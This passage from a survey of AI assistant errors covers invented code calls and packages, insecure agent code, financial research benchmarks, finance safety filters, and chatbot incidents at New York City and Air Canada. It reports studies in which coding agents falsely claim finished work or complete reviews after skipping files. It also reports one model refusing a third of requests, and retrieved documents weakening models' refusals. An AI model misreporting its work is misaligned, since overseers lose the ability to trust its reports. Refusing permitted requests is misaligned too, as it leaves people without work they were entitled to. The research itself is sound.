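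Suppose a programmer is building an invoicing website with an assistant's help. These are four ways in which its code could fail:

| Failure | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A function that does not exist | `invoices.delete_older_than(30)`, when the library can only delete invoices one at a time | The program stops at that line |
| A call valid only in an older version | `invoice.export("pdf")`, which the library's makers have since replaced with `invoice.save_as("pdf")` | The program works with the old version and stops with the new one |
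| A package that does not exist | An instruction to install an invoice-reading package that nobody has published | The installation fails, unless someone has since published a package with that name |
| A security flaw in working code | A page that displays whichever invoice number is in the web address, without checking whose invoice it is | Everything seems to work, but customers can read each other's invoices |

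The first two failures usually show themselves. The last can stay hidden for years, because no ordinary test asks for someone else's invoice.

### Rare functions and the wrong page of the manual

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library or online service offers to other programs. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether models call these functions correctly in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. The team, then at Amazon, prepared 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The model received the opening lines of a program and a comment describing the next step, and had to write the call.

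The researchers then tried each call on a dummy function that took the same arguments as the real one, and counted the call as valid if the dummy accepted it. A call with the right arguments but a wrong value, such as the name of the wrong file, would pass.

They also counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code for training models. They called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times and common if more than 100 times. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

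| | Common | In between | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 | 66.4 |
| Documentation every time | 54.6 | 53.3 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.1 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 74.6 |

The first row fits the theory that models invent facts when the real ones were rare in their training data. All twelve models in the study, including those built specially for code, did much worse on rare functions.

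In the second row, GPT-4o wrote a first attempt, software used that attempt to search the documentation, and GPT-4o tried again with the best match in its prompt. It did better on rare functions this way but much worse on common ones. The researchers had set the search to find the right page only half the time, and GPT-4o's score on common functions was not much above 50%. It probably followed whatever page it received, even when its first attempt had been correct.

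A more accurate search would do less harm. For StarCoder2-3B, a small coding model, documentation hurt performance on common functions unless the search was right more than 80 percent of the time. With a perfect search, the model's overall score rose from 41.8 to 87.1 percent. Most of that gain came from the list of a function's arguments. With only the function's name, the model scored 52.7 percent.

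The third row shows the results of selective retrieval. The software searches the documentation only if the function in the first attempt isn't in the index, or if the model's confidence is too low. Models build a name out of several pieces, each with its own probability, and the researchers defined confidence as the lowest of these:

confidence = min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ).

If the pieces of a name have probabilities of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.62, the confidence is 0.62. This is below the cutoff of 0.8, so the software searches. GPT-4o needed documentation for 3 percent of the common functions and 51 percent of the rare ones.

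Checking only whether the function exists would not have been enough. With that check alone, StarCoder2-3B got 36.0 percent of rare calls right, compared with 46.1 percent when it always received documentation. Sometimes it had called a real function that was wrong for the task, or passed the wrong arguments to the right function. Legal assistants have the same problem when they cite a real case that doesn't support the claim.

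Jain and colleagues tried selective retrieval on five models, and it raised each model's overall score by 7 to 16 points. Even with retrieval, GPT-4o got nearly half of the rare calls wrong, although it had to write only one line each time.

Newer assistants are often *coding agents*, which edit files, run commands and read the results, so they can correct an invented call after seeing the error. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) examined how models work out what an unfamiliar function does by trying inputs on it. Hallucination accounted for only 0.7 percent of the three strongest models' failures. Poor reasoning was a much bigger cause. For instance, a model would stop experimenting even though its explanation contradicted an example it had already seen. The 0.7 percent is a share of failures, which another language model classified, so it doesn't show how often a model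 would invent a call it couldn't test.

Using a model grader to spot invented calls is risky. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) covers moving code from one version of an API to another. In one set of code, half of the calls that a model grader flagged were valid, and the grader missed eight invalid ones. A checker that didn't rely on a model's judgment raised no false alarms, but it missed some invented calls whose names matched real functions.

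### Packages that nobody has published

Programmers install packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half of the models' tasks came from questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

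The researchers took package names from any installation commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages it would use for the task. They checked the names against lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, which were all versions of GPT, and 21.7 percent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6 percent.

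Only about 7 percent of the output contained an installation command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. The percentages therefore measure how often a model asked for a recommendation gives a bad one, not how many of its programs would fail to install.

Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39 percent it never appeared again. Different models rarely invented the same name, and 81 percent of the names came from only one model.

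Few of the invented package names were simple misspellings. Nearly half differed from the closest real name by at least six added, deleted or changed characters. About 9 percent of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes confused the two languages.

Package names that assistants repeatedly invent create a risk for the software supply chain, the outside code that a program depends on. Someone could publish harmful code under one of these names, and a programmer who trusted the assistant might install it. Checking that the package exists would not reveal the problem, so she also needs to know who published it and whether other people have used it safely.

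Invented package names are harder to count because someone can later register a real package under the same name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three fixes on two small open models. The first was retrieval, which added to the prompt five short statements about what real packages are for. The second was to ask the model whether its suggestions were valid and have it try again if the answer was no. The third was to train the model further on its earlier answers, with the invented packages removed.

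| Invented packages | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best, but it made DeepSeek Coder much worse at programming. The share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. CodeLlama's score fell only from 19.6 to 16.4 percent, but it was much lower to begin with. The claim in the paper's abstract that the fixes maintain code quality is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek result.

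Asking CodeLlama to check its packages hardly helped, because it tended to call every package valid. Retrieval caused no reported loss of code quality. In a later test, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval cut the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7 to 11.5 percent across eight models, some of them very small. The rate without retrieval would have been 32.3 percent if Python's built-in modules, which programmers don't need to install, had been counted as hallucinations.

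Larger recent models do better than those eight, but not better than the best model of 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on five newer models and found rates from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The early figure of about 5 percent for commercial models therefore still holds. The wide gap between commercial and open models may no longer hold, because DeepSeek V3.2, an open model far larger than most of those in the first study, scored 4.8 percent.

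The ranking again depends on what researchers count. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers that contained one, 2.2 percent. It refused 32 percent of the requests, and a refusal contains no packages. Excluding refusals, its share of answers with an invented package rises to about 3.1 percent, close to the highest share, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.4 percent.

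### Code that works but isn't secure

Hammond Pearce and colleagues published an early study of insecure generated code, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They tested GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, in situations where a careless completion would create a security flaw. About 40 percent of the completions were vulnerable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from about 37 to 27 percent.

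These studies tested the assistant alone, but a programmer using one might notice the flaw and fix it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had people work on security-related tasks with or without an assistant. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect. People who wrote C code with an assistant produced 10 percent more security bugs than those without one.

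Programmers' misplaced confidence in their code may matter more than the exact number of bugs. A programmer who thinks her code is secure has little reason to look for a flaw, and the flaw won't trigger an error message.

Two newer benchmarks test coding agents on much larger tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built one of them from 186 features of real Python projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran one set of tests to check whether the new version worked and another to check whether it had the same flaw.

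Of the agents tested in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. It produced a working feature in 57 percent of the tasks, but the feature was also secure in only 11.8 percent, so about four out of five of its working features were vulnerable.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability was the basis for three tasks, 450 in total, in which the agent had to fill in a function, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Five of the six models tested wrote working code in about 90 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 percent.

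Both teams chose features that human programmers had got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with complicated fixes in large projects. So we can't tell from these results whether agents write less secure code than people do, or how much everyday code is insecure. The tasks also differ, so comparing 11.8 with 25.1 percent doesn't measure progress. But the Copilot studies warned that working code can easily be insecure, and that is still true of code from much stronger models.

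One agent, running the model Kimi-K3, had to write code that imports uploaded files. It wrote its own tests, found a bug, fixed it and added more tests. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functionality tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a function that is safe only for files from a trusted source. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same function.

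The agents did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where the necessary check belongs next to the code it protects. Averaged over the six models, they wrote working and secure code in 34 percent of those tasks, but in less than 1 percent of the tasks where the danger was revealing private information. To avoid that flaw, a programmer has to think about who should see what, which the task description didn't specify.

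Reminding models to write secure code helps. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| | Working code | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

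The reminder changed the share of working code by at most about three percentage points. Zhao and colleagues got worse results with the older models. When they asked agents to identify the likely weakness first, or told them what it was, security improved but the share of working features fell by about seven points.

Researchers who work on Alibaba's Qwen models helped create the newer benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write its tests and task descriptions. The model finished in the middle of the field, so there is no obvious sign that these ties gave it an advantage.

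Even with the reminder to write secure code, most code was insecure or broken, and private information was still poorly protected. A programmer who asks for secure code will probably get better code, but she still has to decide which customers may see which invoices and test that the program enforces those rules.

### False reports of finished work

An agent may change dozens of files and then return a short report. The programmer often relies on that report to decide what to check, so a false statement in it can hide all the other errors.

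In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents' reports from real sessions with programmers. In one session, a user said that database tables were missing. The agent added code and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

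The researchers compared 435 reports with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37 percent, plus or minus about 5 points. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true by luck.

In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, 69 percent of the claims overstated the agent's success. Resolving each problem took the user 4.3 more messages on average. But these are only the cases that users noticed, and a false claim that nobody challenges could cause much more trouble.

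Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, for example for security problems in a billing service, and to describe how much they had covered. All the files would have fitted into the model's prompt at once. Software counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

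| What the agent did | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) |
| Skipped files and claimed to have read them all | 409 (36%) |

More than half of the 1,140 reviews were therefore misleading about what the agent had read. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, its review falsely claimed to be complete 59 percent of the time and otherwise disclosed the gap. Only 10 percent of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews made that false claim, but 66 percent didn't mention the skipped files.

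The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Someone who read only the reports could not have told the two groups apart.

The count of opened files came from the agents' records, but a model grader, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the agents claimed in their reports. The grader's task was fairly narrow because it already had the list of skipped files.

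An agent's false reports are easier to check than many legal or medical claims, because its commands and their results are usually on record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with that record. It scored 93 percent on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms against the detector. The same model scored about 80 percent when the researchers gave it the report and the record and asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

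## What do cases from finance, government advice and customer service show?

Many questions in finance have answers that anyone can check, because listed American companies must file public reports, where a figure such as revenue appears on a particular page. Researchers can therefore test whether an assistant's mistakes come from finding the wrong page or from misusing the right one, and they have run controlled tests of this kind since 2023. For government advice and customer service, the best-known evidence is two incidents, one involving New York City's chatbot and the other Air Canada's. These incidents show what harm a wrong answer can do, but not how often chatbots give one.

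### Finding the page and using it

In *FINANCEBENCH* (2023), Islam, Kannappan and colleagues assembled 10,231 questions about the filings of 40 companies, such as what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in 2022. In November 2023 they tested several models on 150 of the questions and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo answered only 9 percent correctly from memory and declined to answer nearly all the rest. The table shows the results when the models received documents.

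| What the model received | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from a search of all 360 filings | GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| Passages from a search of the right filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 |
| The whole filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 |
| The pages containing the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 |

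The paper's best-known result, shown in the first row, is that GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval failed on 81 percent of the questions, mostly by refusing to answer. Llama 2 got the same number right but gave five times as many wrong answers, which makes it a much worse assistant for an analyst who might believe them.

Supplying the right pages raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers from 29 to 128. The number of wrong answers did not fall, going from 20 to 22, because the model now answered every question. But the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 41 to 15 percent.

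Giving the model the whole filing worked almost as well as giving it the right pages. But Islam and colleagues had to cut the longest filings short. *AgenticRAG* (2026), which uses the same test, puts the average filing at 143 pages. The order of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo scored 78 percent when the question came after the filing but only 25 percent when it came before. Islam and colleagues suspect that the model lost track of the question.

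The 22 wrong answers in the last row show that a model can have the right page and still get the figure wrong. One of the questions asks for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization in 2021 as a percentage of revenue. (These are yearly charges that spread the cost of things like factories and patents over their useful lives.) The charges are in the cash flow statement and revenue is in the income statement. Suppose an invented company's filing contains these lines, in millions of dollars:

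| | 2021 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: revenue | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Income statement: amortization of patents | 80 | 80 |
| Cash flow statement: depreciation and amortization | 320 | 300 |

The correct answer is 320 ÷ 8,000 = 4.0 percent. A model that takes revenue from the neighboring column gets 320 ÷ 6,400 = 5.0 percent, and one that uses the amortization line from the income statement gets 80 ÷ 8,000 = 1.0 percent. Either wrong answer could come with a clear calculation and links to the correct pages. An analyst who followed the links would find every number on the cited page, but to catch the error would still have to notice that one number was for the wrong year or item.

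### Financial research in 2025 and 2026

In newer tests, the model has to find the documents itself. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gave models access to Google and to the company filings in EDGAR, and asked them 537 questions written by finance professionals. The tasks ranged from looking up a quarter's revenue to comparing a year of results with managers' forecasts or estimating how much a company could spend on acquisitions. A language model checked each answer against the key points of the expert's answer and looked for contradictions.

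OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score across the nine kinds of question, with 46.8 percent correct. Across all the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly ahead, with 52.0 percent correct to o3's 51.4 percent. An answer from o3 took about three minutes and cost $3.79, while an expert needed 17 minutes and cost $25.66. This comparison leaves out the time needed to check o3's answers, which matters because about half of them were wrong.

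Scores have risen since then. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.4 percent on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, an updated version of the test. The company has also published a harder version with 927 questions, *Finance Agent v2*. As of June 2026, no model had scored above 58 percent on it with partial credit, or above 46 percent when an answer had to be perfect. By the end of August, the best score with partial credit was 60.6 percent, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers. The models could handle simple lookups, but the best score on the hardest kinds of question, including financial modeling, was 23 percent.

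*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that current models have largely mastered extracting figures from filings. Its own test has 220 requests of the kind an investor might give an analyst, and former analysts and bankers wrote an average of 52 grading criteria for each. The best system met 56.0 percent of the criteria, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest general model, met 49.2 percent. Samaya created both the best system and the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

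A report loses points for what it leaves out as well as for errors, so these scores aren't error rates. Samaya's system met 80 percent of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the requests, such as finding the number of employees at US Steel, but only 37 percent on the hardest third. One of the hardest requests was to identify Nike's newly announced partner and then compare several companies' filings to see how much revenue depended on the partnership.

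Some of the failures happened because models relied on memory when they could have searched. Models that went straight to a web address they remembered ran into many more bad addresses than models that searched for the page.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports higher scores, from 60 to 90 percent, on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The tasks differ too much for these figures to be comparable. AllMind cites a test of complete research reports in which professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI systems scored 2.31.

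### Documents can weaken a model's refusals

An assistant also has to refuse harmful requests, and developers train models to do so. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study done at Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested whether access to a trusted corpus makes these models even safer.

Researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the models.

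| | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Only about 5 percent of the searches returned a paragraph containing a harmful answer, so harmful documents explain little of the increase. For Llama 3 8B, 82 percent of unsafe responses came after a search that returned only safe documents.

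The researchers read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. A separate test with harmless questions confirmed that models ignore this instruction. When the researchers supplied random paragraphs, one model still answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, which it could only have done from memory.

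An and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. Models learn to refuse harmful questions asked on their own, and a request to summarize some documents may look like a different, harmless task. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Gemma seemed to become slightly safer when given safe documents, but it also refused 22 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it had received. It was bad at using documents, so it often refused regardless of the question.

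The increase isn't inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. All eleven models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Researchers were still developing tests for the problem in 2026, including *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Even so, a company can't assume that a model will remain as safe once it is connected to a corpus. Testing the model alone can also exaggerate a danger. Most of the prompts that An and colleagues had optimized to defeat Llama 3 8B's refusals stopped working when the researchers added documents.

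An and colleagues' list of harmful requests includes tailored financial advice and the unauthorized practice of law. They acknowledge that a legal assistant's customers pay for answers to legal questions. An answer that counts as a violation in one product can therefore be what another product is meant to provide.

### Rules that belong to one sector

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also from Bloomberg, proposes 14 categories of risk for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Some, such as offensive language and the disclosure of personal information, would apply to almost any business. Others are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell and which broker to use. "Financial services misconduct" covers market manipulation, bribery and the use of information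 that is not yet public.

Suppose a customer asks a broker's AI assistant whether to buy shares today in SPY, a fund that follows the American stock market. The assistant says yes, because shares have usually risen over the long run. American brokers must act in the best interest of the ordinary investors they advise, but the assistant never asked whether the customer needs the money next month. A general safety test would still pass the answer, because nothing in it is violent, hateful or false.

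Even an accurate answer can cause problems, since an assistant that tells a trader about an unannounced merger could help him trade illegally. MLCommons, whose list of hazards many developers use, accepts specialized advice if it comes with a disclaimer. That may be reasonable for a general chatbot, but it may not satisfy the rules for a broker.

To test how well existing safety filters handle such cases, the Bloomberg team had people try to provoke violations from several question-answering systems for finance. Annotators labeled 5,898 of the 10,400 requests as violations. The researchers then ran four publicly available filters, first with their original instructions and then with the financial categories added. They also tried the filters on 649 ordinary business questions that experts wrote.

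| Filter | Violations caught, original instructions | Violations caught, finance added | Ordinary questions flagged, finance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

No filter caught more than 35 percent of the violating requests, and the one that caught the most also flagged a third of the ordinary questions. The filters did even worse on the systems' answers, catching at most 12 percent of the violations with their original instructions and at most 25 percent when finance was added to those instructions.

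The filters did badly on categories their makers never had in mind, but also on violence, weapons, crime and similar subjects, which they were supposed to cover. With their original instructions, they caught between 23 and 46 percent of requests on those subjects. The test requests were designed to cause trouble, so the catch rates don't measure how often customers run into a violation.

General filters can also be too strict. An investor may have good reason to ask whether a company has used child labor, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that the question would count as a violation under many general safety lists.

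### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City's chatbot for business owners gave polite, plausible advice that was illegal to follow. Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023 as a guide to city government. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (March 2024) reported that it had told employers they could take their workers' tips and landlords that they could discriminate by source of income.

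When the reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot answered no. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, refusing these tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* reported that the chatbot also answered that shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

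The chatbot ran on Microsoft's technology and was supposed to take its information from the city's websites, which suggests it used some form of retrieval. The search may have missed the page on rental assistance, the model may have misread it, or the model may have answered from memory. An investigator couldn't tell which of these happened from the answers alone and would need a record of what the chatbot retrieved for each question.

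The city left the chatbot online, according to the Associated Press's *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). Adams promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe," THE CITY (2024) reported. A spokesperson said that the site labeled the chatbot a test version and encouraged users to double-check its answers. By April the site also carried a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). That warning is hard to reconcile with the chatbot's purpose, since a shop owner who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking about the law.

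Almost two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called it "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap.

Reporters found these errors by asking the chatbot questions they chose themselves. They showed that it repeatedly misstated important laws, but we can't tell from their examples what share of business owners received bad advice.

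### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, considered a single wrong answer from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week.

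Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated this rule, so the reply, like some of the legal assistants' answers, cited a real source that contradicted it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission." In his view a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

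Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on its misleading answer. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Lawyers, by contrast, answer to the court for what they file.

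He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher. His decision lists every fare and tax correctly, but he got two of the sums wrong by $10 each.

The case may be a weak guide to future disputes. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that submitted such terms, or displayed a clear warning next to the chatbot, might have a better defense.

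It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been an older kind of program that picks from replies written by employees, in which case a person wrote the mistake. The decision is therefore evidence about who pays when a company's chatbot misleads a customer, but it shouldn't count as an example of a language model hallucinating.

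## Why do errors persist when an assistant can look up the source?

For an assistant to answer from a source, the corpus must contain the answer, the search must find the right passage, the software must pass it on, and the model must read it correctly. Suppose each of these four steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four succeed in

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

of cases, so about one question in five goes wrong somewhere. Perfecting the search alone would still leave about one in seven.

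Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, listed such failures after building three assistants at Deakin University in Australia. One helped doctoral students review research papers, another answered questions about the material in a course with 200 students, and the third answered 1,000 biomedical questions from scientific articles. The table lists the seven failures, with invented examples in which a doctor asks a hospital's assistant for a table of a drug's doses at each level of kidney function.

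| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing content | The corpus has nothing on the drug, but the assistant answers anyway |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The right passage ranks twelfth, and the system keeps only ten |
| Not in context | The search finds the passage, but the software drops it while trimming the prompt to size |
| Not extracted | The model receives the passage but takes the dose from a different one |
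| Wrong format | The doctor gets a paragraph instead of a table |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer recommends "a lower dose" without a number |
| Incomplete | The answer covers mild and moderate kidney disease but omits severe disease, which is in the same passage |

In the last four rows, the model has the right passage and still gives a poor answer, so a better search would not help. The first failure is dangerous because even strong models often invent an answer when the documents are insufficient, according to research cited in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026).

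The list is a useful checklist, but Barnett and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred. In the biomedical case, GPT-4 wrote the answers, an automated grader flagged likely errors, and people without medical expertise inspected them. The paper gives the corpus size as 4,017 documents in some places and 15,000 in others.

### Causes of error in the legal products

Magesh and colleagues tested three legal products in 2024 and classified the hallucinations by cause. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinations that each cause contributed to.

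| Cause | What happened | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | The search missed the most relevant sources | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Inapplicable authority | The answer relied on a source that does not apply, such as an overruled case | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Reasoning error | The model misread a source or drew the wrong conclusion from it | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
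| Sycophancy | The assistant went along with the user's mistake | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The columns add up to more than 1 (1.19, 1.04 and 1.20) because one hallucination can have several causes. For example, if a search returns only a case from the wrong state and the model then misreports what that case decided, the answer counts in each of the first three rows.

Multiplying these shares by the number of hallucinations gives rough counts. Poor retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 13 by Westlaw's assistant. Inapplicable authority contributed to about 13 by Lexis+ AI and 15 by Westlaw's assistant, and reasoning errors to about 10 and 40. Westlaw's assistant produced 32 more hallucinations than Lexis+ AI, so nearly the whole difference seems to come from how the model reasoned about its sources. Westlaw's longer answers may explain part of that difference.

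Magesh and colleagues had to infer these causes because the products listed the documents they had retrieved but didn't show which excerpts the model received. When asked about certain deadlines in bankruptcy court, for example, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt may have left out which court the case concerned, or the model may have ignored that information. LexisNexis could presumably check its own records, but outside researchers don't have access to them.

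### Searching for the wrong thing

Lexis+ AI made a simpler retrieval mistake when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine". Under this doctrine, a defendant's mistake about the facts is no excuse if the act would have been immoral even had the defendant's beliefs been true. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a label for especially immoral conduct that can get an immigrant deported. The two phrases share a word and appear in similar contexts, so a search based on similarity can easily confuse them.

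The bar exam question about the plane crash shows a different problem. It asked about a motion to dismiss, and Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases. The articles matched the question's wording, but the legal issue was negligence. Law students learn to identify the issue before looking for the governing rule, whereas the assistant apparently searched without taking that first step.

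Even a search on the right issue can return a passage that doesn't apply. Suppose two neighboring states have identical statutes, except that one gives accident victims two years to sue and the other gives them three. The two passages will have almost the same vector, and a question that doesn't name the state will match both equally well. The same happens with doses for adults and children, or with manuals for two versions of a programming library. Magesh and colleagues add that a rule from the right place and time may still not apply, because it covers only a special situation the client isn't in.

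One fix is to store the date, jurisdiction or version with each passage and filter by it. Barnett and colleagues found that adding just the file name and passage number helped their course assistant extract the right information. They also advise splitting documents carefully, because short passages can lack what the model needs to answer and long ones bring in irrelevant text. They give no measurements for either fix.

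In a common version of query rewriting called HyDE, a model writes a hypothetical answer and the software searches for passages that resemble it. If the hypothetical answer is about the wrong disease, the software may retrieve evidence about that disease.

Byeolhee Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, tried to avoid this by having the model write two descriptions, one of the likely correct answer (*H*⁺) and one of the most plausible wrong answer (*H*⁻). The software scores each passage *d* as

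*S*(*d*) = similarity(*d*, *H*⁺) − λ × similarity(*d*, *H*⁻),

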